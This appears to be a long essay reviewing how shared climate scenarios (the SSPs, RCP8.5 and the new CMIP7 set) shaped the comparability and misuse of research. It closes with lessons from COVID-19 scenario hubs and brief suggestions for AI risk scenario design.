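*The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, describes the largest such analysis, which appeared in *Nature* in 2023. The analysis covered 1,152 of the scenarios collected for the IPCC's sixth assessment and estimated how much of the variation in each quantity came from the climate target, the model and all other assumptions. Two models had supplied 49 percent of the collection's entries, so the researchers drew equal numbers of samples from each combination of model and warming category to keep the most productive teams from dominating the results. They divided the interaction between model and target, which averaged 16 percent of the variation in 2050, equally between the two.

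For greenhouse gas emissions and most uses of fossil fuels without carbon capture, the climate target explained most of the variation between scenarios. This partly follows from the method, since the researchers sorted scenarios by warming, which depends on emissions. Still, it shows that models give broadly similar results for how far coal use has to fall to meet a given target.

The models agree much less on what replaces it. The choice of model was the main source of spread for solar power after 2030, and for nuclear and hydropower even before then. It explained about 60 percent of the spread in electricity use in each of the three sectors studied (industry, transport and buildings), but about 40 percent of the spread in electricity's share of each sector's energy. For bioenergy use in transport in 2050, one model's median was 4 to 40 times the medians of the others.

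Assumptions other than the target and the model were seldom the main source of variation in the results. Over 90 percent of the runs in the collection used SSP2, so assumptions about society hardly varied and couldn't explain much of the variation, even if they matter. The analysis shows that teams can report very different amounts of solar power when nearly all of them start from the same assumptions about society, with nearly the same population and income.

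### When the society varied as well

Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green (2024), in *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model?*, ran a similar analysis on the SSP database itself, which by then held 126 runs from six models. The runs represent all five SSPs well, though not every model covered every SSP. For each quantity, they fitted regressions with every combination of three factors: the SSP, the model, and cumulative emissions as a measure of climate ambition. They then averaged how much each factor improved the fit across all the orders in which the factors could be added. They separately reported whatever the factors' average effects could not explain.

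The two analyses agree where society has little influence and part ways where it has more.

| Quantity | Main source of spread, runs mostly on SSP2 | Main source of spread, runs on all five SSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel use without carbon capture | Climate target | Climate target |
| Hydropower | Model | Model |
| Solar power after 2030 | Model | Model |
| Total energy used by consumers | Climate target (49% in 2050) | SSP by 2100, followed by the target |
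| Energy use in homes and offices | Not the SSP, which hardly varied | SSP |

The choice of SSP has the largest effect on projected energy demand, because more people with more money use more energy. It has much less effect on wind power, which depends mainly on each model's assumptions about costs, progress and limits on expansion. For some technologies, such as fossil fuels with carbon capture, much of the spread came from particular combinations of model, SSP and climate target. A few models used a great deal of carbon capture, but only under certain SSPs or strict targets. The authors consider guidance to policymakers least reliable for those technologies.

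One detail of their method is telling. They could have measured climate ambition by the RCP in each run's name, but chose not to, because baseline emissions differed so much between models even for the same combination of SSP and RCP. Two runs could carry the same label and start from very different problems. (When they tried the labels as a check, most results changed little.)

### The same change in society, six responses

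To learn how models respond to a particular assumption, teams have to run an experiment together, because a variance split of existing runs shows only that the models differ. *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues, 2017) reports such an experiment. Six integrated assessment models started from SSP2 and moved towards SSP1 or SSP3 by changing five groups of assumptions, alone and together. Each model ran the same 23 scenarios without climate policy and another 23 with a carbon price, for a total of 276 runs.

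The table gives the change in cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry without climate policy. Each cell shows the median and, in brackets, the range across the six models. The rows don't add up to the total, because each row includes its factor's interactions with the other factors.

| Assumption changed | SSP2 to SSP1, 2010–2050 | SSP2 to SSP3, 2010–2050 | SSP2 to SSP3, 2050–2090 |
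|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −12% (−20 to −5) | +13% (−3 to +31) | +10% (+8 to +35) |
| Energy needed per unit of income | −10% (−18 to −6) | +9% (+2 to +29) | +24% (+4 to +44) |
| Income per person | +5% (+3 to +8) | −9% (−21 to −3) | −44% (−86 to −35) |
| Availability of fossil fuels | −2% (−8 to 0) | +4% (0 to +8) | +17% (0 to +21) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to +2) | +2% (0 to +6) | +4% (+2 to +11) |
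| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | 0% (−1 to +1) | +1% (−5 to +8) |

SSP1 lowers emissions in all six models, but the largest reduction up to 2050 is four times the smallest. Over the same period, SSP3 raises emissions in some models and lowers them in others. With a carbon price in place, the results for the second half of the century range from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 92 percent.

Energy use per unit of income is one of the two strongest influences on emissions, but the SSPs describe it largely in words, so each team had to choose its own numbers. Population, the item researchers borrow most often, barely affects emissions before 2050, though it matters in studies of floods and heat because it determines how many people are exposed. Which numbers are worth fixing therefore depends on what the studies are about, and a field can easily standardise the quantities that are simplest to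 agree on and leave out those that most affect its results.

Specifying more numbers would not have removed all the differences between models. The SSPs do supply income figures, yet estimates of the effect of slower growth on emissions up to 2050 still ranged from 3 to 21 percent across models. These differences reflect competing views of how an economy responds, which a shared pathway is supposed to reveal.

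### What a common pathway leaves open

Modellers have to align starting values separately. The SSP figures for population and income begin in 2010, and models can differ on how much coal the world was burning that year. Before climate modellers ran the SSP-based scenarios in CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which groups worldwide simulate the same futures, researchers harmonised the emissions so that they joined up with common historical data. This removes an artificial jump at the start but does not affect how the models diverge afterwards.

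Definitions need the same treatment. Studies of the economic damage from climate change can use the same SSP and the same amount of warming but count different losses, as the two fraud teams did. People who worked on the sixth assessment have asked for common standards for defining and reporting impacts, because results from coordinated projects are often still hard to compare.

This evidence does not show how large the spread would be without the SSPs. Climate researchers have had some set of common emissions scenarios since 1990, so there is no comparison group without them. Comparing studies from before and after the SSPs would not help much, because models, computers and the size of the literature changed over the same years.

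The variance splits allow a rough estimate of how much shared pathways improved comparability. If teams had each chosen their own assumptions about society, and those had varied about as much as the five SSPs, the part of the spread that comes from the choice of SSP would have become hidden disagreement between their studies. Agreeing on a pathway removes that disagreement. The gain would be considerable for total energy demand late in the century, where the choice of SSP accounts for the largest part of the spread, and small for wind power. This estimate may overstate the benefit, because teams choosing independently might have varied less than the SSPs do. Many would probably have used the same United Nations population forecast anyway.

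### What the IPCC's authors found

In a statement from IIASA (2020), Bas van Ruijven argued that it becomes "more straightforward to assess the literature" once many studies use comparable scenarios. He had an interest in the SSPs' success, since he was then co-chair of their coordinating committee, ICONICS. The IPCC's sixth assessment, whose main reports appeared in 2021 and 2022, soon tested his claim.

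The shared pathways made some comparisons possible. Special reports in 2018 and 2019 drew conclusions that depend on many studies having used the same contrasting descriptions of future society. The 2018 report concluded that a world of inequality, poverty and little cooperation may be unable to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The 2019 report on land concluded that the risks of desertification and food shortages depend strongly on social conditions as well as on temperature.

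The main assessment also linked the work of its three working groups more closely than earlier assessments had. The groups cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The physical climate group supplied emulators, which are simple climate models tuned to reproduce its findings. The emissions group used them to calculate the warming from each of its scenarios, so its estimates were consistent with the physical climate group's findings.

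The impacts group relied less on scenarios. It sorted much of its evidence by warming level, such as 1.5 or 2 degrees, and made a key for converting between levels and scenarios. A study of wheat yields at 2 degrees could then be used regardless of which pathway it was based on or how old that pathway was. But a warming level contains no information about the people living through it, so authors still had to consider how poor or well prepared those people would be. AI researchers could similarly report a risk at a given level of capability instead of in a given year, but they would also have to say how widely people were using the systems.

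Timing caused the most trouble. The physical climate group assessed results from CMIP6, while the studies available to the impacts group relied almost entirely on the previous round, CMIP5, or on still older scenarios. The same mismatch had weakened the IPCC's 2007 report, and the parallel process was meant to fix it. Matching scenario names made the mismatch harder to notice. Three of the new scenarios each have the same warming effect in 2100 as an earlier RCP, but they contain a different mix of gases and particles, and many of the newer climate models project more warming in response.

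The emissions group received the last emulators shortly before its deadline and had to recalculate figures several times as the physical climate group revised its findings. Other chapters used the sorted scenarios less than their authors had hoped. The group might not have managed the step at all without the extra time created by COVID-19 delays.

Co-chairs of all three groups spoke at the 2022 conference, and IIASA summarises their remarks. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, for the physical climate group, recalled that the terms "core scenarios" and "SSPs" met objections when the summary came up for approval, and that the text then called the scenarios illustrative. Hans-Otto Pörtner, for the impacts group, said that his group had used scenarios unsystematically, and warned that a systems view based on them was still incomplete and could mislead. Jim Skea, for the emissions group, complained of a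 lack of variety, because a small group of European models had supplied over 70 percent of the scenarios and more than 90 percent of the studies used SSP2. That made it difficult to draw conclusions about the importance of social and economic development, which the SSPs were built partly to study.

Skea's complaint shows that sharing a set of pathways can make studies too uniform. Teams could choose from five pathways, but most used the same one, which made the assessment more consistent but reduced the contrast it needed.

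### Odd pairings and local versions

In principle, researchers can combine any SSP with any RCP, but integrated assessment models could reach the warming of RCP8.5 only in SSP5, and could not get SSP3 down to 2.6 watts per square metre. Many impact studies still used combinations that the models could not reach. This was reasonable in some cases, because the conflict hardly affects a study that takes only population from SSP3 or looks only a decade or two ahead, and a deliberately odd pairing can test how sensitive a finding is. These reasons don't apply to a study that describes poverty, energy and climate together in 2090, and an assessor who combines that study with others includes a future that the models could not produce.

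The names of the newer scenarios can lead readers to make the opposite mistake. A label such as SSP2-4.5 records which society the modellers assumed when they calculated the emissions. According to IIASA, many readers thought it meant that climate results for 4.5 watts per square metre could be paired only with SSP2, although the scenario matrix was designed to allow other pairings. Session organisers at the conference asked for clearer guidance, though some valued the freedom of having little.

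Local studies face a further difficulty because a global narrative about regional rivalry doesn't specify how many farms Scotland or Hungary will have. Researchers have to add that detail themselves, a step known as downscaling. Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios*, reviewed 155 studies that developed regional scenarios and identified five perspectives on how to turn the SSP narratives into regional ones. Most studies started from the global narrative. Other teams have written scenarios with local people first and then matched each one to the most similar SSP.

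Both methods can produce something useful for the region, but two local versions of SSP3 may share little except the name, and combining them will not reliably describe a continent. The United States avoided some of this problem in its fourth National Climate Assessment by giving authors in every sector and region the same set of scenario products. This required a central body with the authority to choose the products, and the global research community has no such body.

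### Databases as a second route to comparison

The IPCC's emissions group began with about 3,000 scenarios and kept roughly 1,200 after checking them. Many came from separate projects that studied different questions, but modellers had submitted their results to a common database under the same variable names. This common format let researchers later compare the scenarios and measure how much of the variance in their results came from the models.

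Running the database during the assessment was slow and laborious, and researchers involved recommended a permanent one that modellers could add to at any time. The Scenario Compass now provides this, letting teams upload scenarios to a test area and release them once they appear in a published study.

In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues compared each scenario for the 2025 edition with historical figures for 2010, 2015 and 2020 and with estimates for 2025, mostly allowing a margin of 25 percent either way. Of 1,595 scenarios, only 347 reported everything required and passed. Coal was the most common reason for failure. The world was using about 200 exajoules of energy from coal in 2025, and 966 scenarios fell outside the margin for that figure, presumably because many had assumed coal use would already be falling.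 Scenarios newer than the sixth assessment did no better than older ones, with 54 of 339 passing, compared with 293 of 1,256.

The check protects users from scenarios whose projections for the present are already wrong. It also narrows the evidence, since five families of models account for 303 of the 347 scenarios that pass. A scenario that fails on its 2025 coal figure can still be good for studying what a carbon tax does, so Riahi and colleagues flag the failed scenarios and keep them in the database, but leave them out of the standard view.

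AI researchers may find it easier to start with a common reporting format than with shared scenarios. If every risk study published the compute, capability and deployment it assumed for each year, using agreed definitions, readers could sort the results by assumption and discard those whose assumptions had since proved wrong. Researchers would have to agree on the definitions first, but not on a set of scenarios.

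## Where the climate pathways misled or fell short

The best-known failure of the climate pathways involves the hottest one, RCP8.5, and its successor, SSP5-8.5. For years many researchers treated them as what would happen without climate policy, although the designers of RCP8.5 had chosen it as an extreme case. Critics have also faulted the SSPs for their growth rates, their lack of probabilities and what their storylines leave out. The scenario designers have acted on some of these criticisms and rejected others.

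### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 describes a world with no climate policy and fast population growth. Annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3 degrees above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100.

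The pathway sat at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published at the time, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026). It looked less strange in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had risen 30 percent in a decade, coal use had risen by nearly half, and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

Hausfather and his co-authors partly attribute the "business as usual" label to poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The parallel process saved a lot of time but probably made this worse. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explains that climate modellers treat the reasons behind a pathway as secondary, because they only need a low, a middle and a high case. A modeller who received four files of gas concentrations and knew that the highest came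 from a scenario without climate policy could easily take that file for *the* no-policy future. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, add that different disciplines made competing demands on the same scenarios, and that pathways for exploring extremes were confused with pathways for judging policy. PCIC (2021), a Canadian climate research consortium, noted that the label had become common in both scientific and popular writing.

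Studies that treat RCP8.5 as the expected future overstate the damage to come, and studies that use it as the baseline for judging policy overstate what policy has achieved. RCP8.5 is about 1.7 degrees hotter in 2100 than a scenario in which today's policies continue. But the average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database reaches about 3.5 degrees, against 2.8 with today's policies, so Hausfather and his co-authors attribute about 0.7 degrees of avoided warming to policy and technology. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline would more than double that estimate. Even the 0.7 is rough, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the policies.

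The first serious criticism of RCP8.5 came in 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it and called a fivefold increase in coal use "exceptionally unlikely". SSP5 has the same problem. In its baseline, coal use per person rises sixfold by 2100, while the historical trend is flat, according to AEI's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*. Hausfather and Peters (2020) took the argument to *Nature* in *Emissions*, asking researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The emissions record supports them. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and over the past decade they have run closer to RCP4.5.

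Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, call the episode a failure of self-correction in science. Roger Pielke Jr. is a policy scholar who has criticised the scenarios for years. He and Ritchie argue that the scenarios rest on an outdated picture of the recent past, and that misuse became so common that it ranks among the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a reply in the same magazine (Issues in Science and Technology), called this "wildly off base" and described the continued improvement of scenarios as a normal part of research.

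The charge of bad faith seems too strong, but the correction was slow. Nine years passed between the coal paper and the scenario's replacement. Pielke's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* (2025), published in his newsletter The Honest Broker, reported more than 49,000 Google Scholar results for papers that had used RCP8.5. Many of those papers may have used it properly, as a worst case, but readers have to check each one to know.

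Researchers still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Pielke says it never was. Chris Smith, who helped to design the new scenarios, says it was not an implausible future in 2010 and that action on emissions has since made it one. Hausfather and his co-authors doubt that a tripling of emissions was ever particularly plausible, but think a doubling was. Regular updates can fix the problem Smith describes, a reasonable pathway that went out of date, but if Pielke is right, somebody should have rejected RCP8.5 at the start.

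### Why modellers wanted a very hot pathway

One defence of RCP8.5 is that it was accurate over the period that matters most. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reports that the pathway matched total historical emissions to within 1 percent, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The historical match is weak evidence about 2100, because a cumulative total responds slowly to changes in yearly emissions and the four RCPs barely differ in their early decades. The mid-century result depended on energy outlooks, and the later flattening of emissions has weakened it.

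A better defence is that people need to know about bad outcomes even when these are unlikely. One person quoted by E&E News, in *the worst case climate scenario is gone*, compared this to insurance, which people buy because of the worst outcomes, not the likely ones. A very hot pathway also helps researchers detect physical effects that natural variation would otherwise hide. Neither use requires calling the pathway business as usual. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to see the term go but thought the change "not very substantive". That is fair for a climate modeller, because the simulation runs the same way under any name, but an official who uses the results to decide how high to build a sea wall depends on the name much more.

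The strongest defence of the very high pathways involves the carbon cycle. Warming can cause forests, soils and oceans to release more carbon dioxide or absorb less of it. In earlier rounds, modellers gave every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, set in advance for each pathway, regardless of how the model's own soils and oceans would have responded. These runs could not show how moderate emissions might lead to the concentrations of a higher pathway if the carbon cycle responded strongly to warming. Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues (2024), in *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios*, allow that very high pathways may therefore keep some value as a stand-in for current policies combined with a strong climate response.

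This is still a workaround, because one pathway had to represent both extreme human choices and an extreme natural response, which the scenario matrix was supposed to keep separate. The next round of climate modelling addresses the problem directly by having models calculate concentrations from emissions where they can.

### The seven scenarios that replaced it

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) sets out seven scenarios for CMIP7, the new round. Work began with a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. The team then held two webinars, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people, and opened a later draft for public comment. Integrated assessment modellers started work on the numbers in September 2024, and the emissions data became public two years later.

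Van Vuuren and his co-authors judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. When designing the new scenarios, they expected the set to span about 1.5 to almost 3.5 degrees of warming in 2100, with the highest emissions about a third above today's. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the final versions through a simple climate model 841 times, varying how the climate and the carbon cycle respond. The table gives the median warming from those runs and the range containing 90 percent of them.

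| Scenario | What happens | SSP used | Carbon dioxide in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | SSP5 | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue | SSP2 | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policy arrives late | SSP2 | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
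| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 degrees | SSP2 | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5 degrees, then heavy carbon removal | SSP2 | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The smallest overshoot that still seems plausible | SSP1 | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

In the same simple model, SSP5-8.5 reaches 4.7 degrees, with emissions of 126 billion tonnes in 2100. The new High scenario has about half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5 from 2024 onwards. The lowest scenarios have also changed, because emissions did not start falling in 2020 as the old ones assumed. Every new scenario passes 1.5 degrees, at least for a time.

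Very hot outcomes remain possible even without the coal use that RCP8.5 assumes. Under the Medium scenario, the chance of reaching 4 degrees is about 3 percent by 2100 and about 25 percent by 2150. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that the warming earlier scenarios projected for 2100 occurs around 2150 in the High scenario.

Much of the design resembles a proposal by Meinshausen and his co-authors for "representative emission pathways". They wanted the climate pathways to start from emissions, stay separate from any story about society, and concentrate on choices governments face in the next ten years. Their list included two routes to 1.5 degrees, one with early action and one with delay, and two pathways based on governments' current objectives and current policies. It also included two "worlds that could have been", one with emissions far above those under current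 policies and one with strong action from 2015. Van Vuuren's team kept much of the logic but required every scenario to be plausible from today's starting point, which excludes the last pair. They also named the scenarios after their emissions alone, which should end the confusion over labels such as SSP2-4.5.

In 2025, Pielke complained that nobody had formally tested whether the draft High scenario was plausible. The draft resembled SSP3-7.0, in which world population approaches 13 billion and coal use grows fivefold. The final High scenario has less warming, 3.3 degrees compared with 3.7 for SSP3-7.0, and Pielke (2026) welcomed the reduction. He also reported that the CMIP7 team had declared SSP3-7.0 implausible, but the passage in their paper mentions only SSP5-8.5.

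In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) remains unconvinced by the new top scenario. He cites Jesse Ausubel's 1995 observation that the carbon content of the world's energy had been declining since 1900, long before climate policy. Van Vuuren and his co-authors had already conceded that High departs deeply from current trends, but they offer reasons it might still happen, such as local opposition to wind farms or a shortage of battery materials. They also admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement. Pielke is right that they could have applied a published test, though the existing tests don't agree with each other.

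### Testing the baselines against history

Emissions equal the number of people, times income per person, times emissions per unit of income. An economist can estimate how fast each has grown and how much that growth has varied, then calculate which emissions totals for 2100 would be in line with that history. All five SSP baselines are highly implausible under one such test. The test's central projection is a warming effect of about 6.5 watts per square metre in 2100, with a reasonable range of 4.5 to 7.0.

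Small errors in growth rates can produce a verdict like that because they compound. After 85 years, income is 5.4 times as high if it grows by 2 percent a year and 12.3 times as high if it grows by 3 percent.

The test's central figure happens to match SSP2, which also reaches about 6.5 watts per square metre without new climate policy. SSP2's total therefore looks ordinary, and the objection is presumably to how SSP2 reaches it. The route hardly matters to a climate modeller, but it matters more to the many researchers who borrow only the population and income figures.

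The SSPs are not forecasts, so even if they fail as predictions, they can still be useful for comparison when a study uses SSP1 or SSP5 as contrasting cases.

A study is less convincing when it adopts SSP2 as its default and reports the result as what to expect. A 2024 update of the SSP figures moved towards slower economic growth. Hausfather finds that income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25 percent lower in most pathways, while SSP2's population that year is a billion higher, at 9.9 billion.

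Pielke (2022) and two colleagues tried another test, comparing scenarios' emissions growth with history and with near-term energy projections. The scenarios that passed lead to 2 to 3 degrees of warming by 2100. Pielke has since written that even 6 watts may be implausible, whereas the best guess from the first test is 6.5. Both tests use real data, but they differ in how much weight they give to recent changes in energy relative to the long-run trend.

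The difficulty would be greater for AI. A test of whether a future resembles past growth would, almost by definition, rule out an economy transformed by AI, which is one of the futures AI risk researchers most want to study.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The new scenarios, like the SSPs, have no probabilities attached. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that several groups have published probabilistic emissions projections, but say these rest on methods and subjective judgements that the research community does not widely share. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". This is still a judgement about probability, though an unquantified one. They also say that High and Very Low, which are near the limits of what is plausible, are probably less likely than the scenarios between them.

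Users need some view of how likely each scenario is, and if the designers don't supply one, users make up their own. Suppose a city expects flood damage of 1 billion dollars in a low scenario, 2 billion in a middle one and 10 billion in a high one. Officials who weight the three equally would expect (1 + 2 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4.3 billion, and officials who took the high scenario for business as usual would plan for 10 billion. But if the designers privately believed that the chances were 45, 50 and 5 percent, their expected damage would be 0.45 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.95 billion. Dropping the high scenario would also be a mistake, because it contributes about a quarter of that expected damage despite its 5 percent chance.

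Something similar happened with RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and his co-authors that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and had never been a likely outcome. Its developers had recorded roughly where it stood among published scenarios, but readers can't tell from the name "RCP8.5" how unusual the pathway is.

Warnings alone have not worked well, as the heavy use of SSP2 showed. Van Vuuren's team now warns readers not to treat the Medium scenario as the most likely one, but because it continues current policy, it is even easier to mistake for a forecast. The ranges in the table could add to the confusion because they cover uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given emissions path, but not about whether emissions will follow that path.

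However, a committee that publishes a probability for a future in which governments abandon climate policy is making a political forecast, and arguments about that number could crowd out the research. Designers could reduce this problem by publishing several groups' estimates separately from the scenarios. Van Vuuren and his co-authors leave room for this by treating likelihood as a question for later research.

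The scenarios became political even though they had no probabilities attached. In May 2025 a White House executive order accused federal agencies of using RCP8.5 misleadingly. A year later President Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. That committee, the IPCC, had made no such admission, since it neither makes nor retires the scenarios. But RCP8.5 had no expiry date, so its replacement was easy to present as an admission of error.

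### What the stories leave out

Researchers who run the SSP framework now list its "no-policy/no-impact baselines" among its problems. *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) calls these baselines artificial. CMIP7 has dealt with the no-policy half of the complaint. None of its scenarios leaves out climate policy, and officials can recognise Medium as a baseline because it contains the policies they have adopted. But researchers lose a direct way of measuring what existing policies have achieved, as the rough estimate of 0.7 degrees illustrates.

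Van Vuuren and his co-authors still leave climate damage out of their scenarios, to avoid double counting and because integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. They concede that the scenarios are plausible only if climate change is assumed to do no harm, and that this matters most for the hottest ones. The High scenario, for example, includes 3.3 degrees of warming but no resulting damage to the economy.

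The climate pathways also cover politics thinly. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala, 2026) finds few narratives centred on participation, accountability or justice. It also finds that the framework's numerical indicators for these principles diverge from the patterns its narratives imply. In the scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment, regions that score high on democracy tend to do well at cutting emissions, so the gap may affect results that modellers care about.

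The dispute over fairness between countries is sharper. Pielke reports in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues analyzed 556 scenarios from the same assessment. In all of them, regions with 60 percent of the world's people still have income per person below the global average in 2050. A policy that looks cheapest in such a scenario may be cheap partly because poor people stay poor and use little energy.

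Van Vuuren and his co-authors reply that their scenarios exist to drive climate models, which respond to total emissions but not consistently to who emits them. They ask other researchers to explore fairer futures using the same climate results. This reply is sound for climate models but less useful to people who study poverty or how emissions cuts are shared, because modellers tend to reuse the social assumptions that came with the data.

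Kanitkar and her co-authors also blame a lack of diversity among the modellers. Pielke's count for CMIP7 partly supports this. Of the 36 institutions behind the scenario paper and its data, 15 are in Europe, two in India, two in Africa and one in China. He goes too far in saying that the public had no opportunity to comment, because the team held an open review in 2024 and the journal held another. His own 2025 article quotes comments that scientists had posted on the draft. But commenting on a finished draft gives people less influence than helping to write it.

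Each SSP also follows a single storyline from start to finish, without the interruptions that wars, pandemics and financial crises cause in real trends. The High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low pathways do change direction, but on a schedule that their designers set in advance.

The SSPs also fall short on new technology. They run to 2100 but include almost nothing about AI, which now makes them look more dated than assuming too much coal would. In a commentary calling for AI to be added, Carlsen and colleagues (2024) argue, according to SEI's summary, that AI could have outsized effects within the period the SSPs cover. Modellers could account for AI's energy demand by adding a term for data centres, but if AI changes income, education, work and government together, the five stories may no longer describe the main ways societies could differ.

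### A redesign that runs to 2030

The review of the SSPs that began in 2026, the Scenario Evolution Process, takes up many of these complaints. The University of Denver page for the project lists the questions it is putting to researchers:

- Which subjects should the scenarios cover beyond climate?
- Should they explore what might happen, or help people work out how to reach a goal?
- Should a society be able to switch from one pathway to another after a crisis?
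- Should the stories include shocks such as pandemics and conflicts, and how?
- Should they extend beyond 2100?

AI does not appear on the list, though a question about shocks leaves room for it.

The organisers are starting by surveying people who make or use scenarios, including policymakers and researchers in fields that had little say before, such as political science. Workshops run until mid-2027. A special issue of the journal *Futures* will collect proposals for a new framework, with drafts due by 3 January 2027, and an expert workshop later that year will propose next steps. The timetable depends partly on money the organisers are still raising.

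The CMIP7 team was free to adopt other stories about society, but most of its modelling groups still used the SSPs. Van Vuuren and his co-authors call this pragmatic, since the SSPs came with detailed numbers and the groups could implement them in the time available. As a result, the climate simulations for the IPCC's next assessment will rest on a framework that its own coordinators are considering replacing. A redesign that finishes in 2030 will probably come too late for that assessment.

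Lock-in like this doesn't require anyone to defend the old pathways on their merits. Each group keeps using them because the data exist, its model is already set up to use them, and other groups' results are based on them. Being able to compare results across groups is also the main benefit of a shared pathway, so designers cannot remove lock-in entirely, but they can limit it by deciding in advance when a pathway expires. The CMIP7 team did break with the past in one respect, by not trying to match the previous round's warming levels. To find out how much of a change in results comes from better climate models, researchers will have to use separate standard experiments that don't depend on any scenario.

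## Shared scenarios in epidemic modelling and bank supervision

The SSPs took eleven years to build, and an AI pathway that took even two would be out of date by the time it was finished. Epidemic modellers and bank supervisors produce scenarios much faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American modelling teams ran a new set of scenarios every two or three months, and the US Federal Reserve tests every large bank against a new hypothetical recession each year. Central banks also share a set of climate scenarios, and in 2025 one of the main inputs to that set turned out to be faulty.

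### Four scenarios every few months

In the first wave of the pandemic, modelling teams studied different interventions under different assumptions, so officials had to decide on lockdowns without any way to combine the results. *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers responded. One group set up a hub that collected forecasts for the next one to four weeks. In December 2020, another started the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which looked months ahead. Nobody could predict that far ahead whether a new variant would spread or how many people would accept a vaccine, so the hub asked what would happen if a variant spread or people accepted a vaccine.

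Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by crossing two questions with two answers each. In the round that prepared for the autumn 2022 booster campaign, for example, one question was whether to offer boosters to all adults or only to older ones, and the other was how well new variants would escape people's immunity. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) reviewed the first 17 rounds in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* and found that three crossed two decisions, six crossed a decision with an uncertainty, and eight crossed two uncertainties. They consider crossing a decision with an uncertainty the most useful design for officials, because it shows whether the best decision depends on something still unknown.

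A coordinating group of 8 to 15 researchers at seven institutions drafted the scenarios and settled them in weekly calls with the modelling teams and public health officials. The hub fixed some assumptions for all the teams and left others open.

| Fixed for all teams | Left to each team |
|---|---|
| Vaccine uptake for the whole country | Uptake in each state |
| Guidance on how well vaccines work, and often limits on how fast immunity fades | The exact course of fading immunity within those limits |
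| The outcomes to project (weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths) and the data to compare them with | The structure of the model and how to fit it to past data |
| The format, which was 23 points on a probability distribution | Most other uncertainties |

The hub left some assumptions open on purpose, because several models are more useful than one only if they differ. The drawback showed in one round, when the hub specified how long immunity lasts on average and how far it falls, but not the shape of the decline in between. Some models were very sensitive to that shape, and the projections disagreed widely.

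Loo and colleagues write that agreeing on a set of scenarios took one to three weeks. Runge and colleagues, who seem to count the whole design process, report a median of 32.5 days and a range of 3 to 86. Publishing the results took about five more weeks, so a typical round lasted two months or slightly more. The hub could move faster in an emergency. It published projections for the Omicron variant on 31 December 2021 and replaced them 11 days later with a new round based on updated scenarios.

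### How the hub pooled its results

At first the hub took the median of the teams' estimates at each quantile. Suppose one team expects 10,000 to 20,000 hospital admissions in some week and another expects 50,000 to 60,000. The median of two values is their average, so the pooled range is 30,000 to 40,000, which both teams think unlikely.

After the first few rounds, the hub began averaging probabilities instead. In the example, the pooled projection gives the lower and higher ranges a 50 percent chance each, so a reader can see that the teams disagree. One outlying model can make such a pool too wide to be useful, so the hub usually dropped the highest and lowest probability at each value before averaging.

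### How long the scenarios lasted

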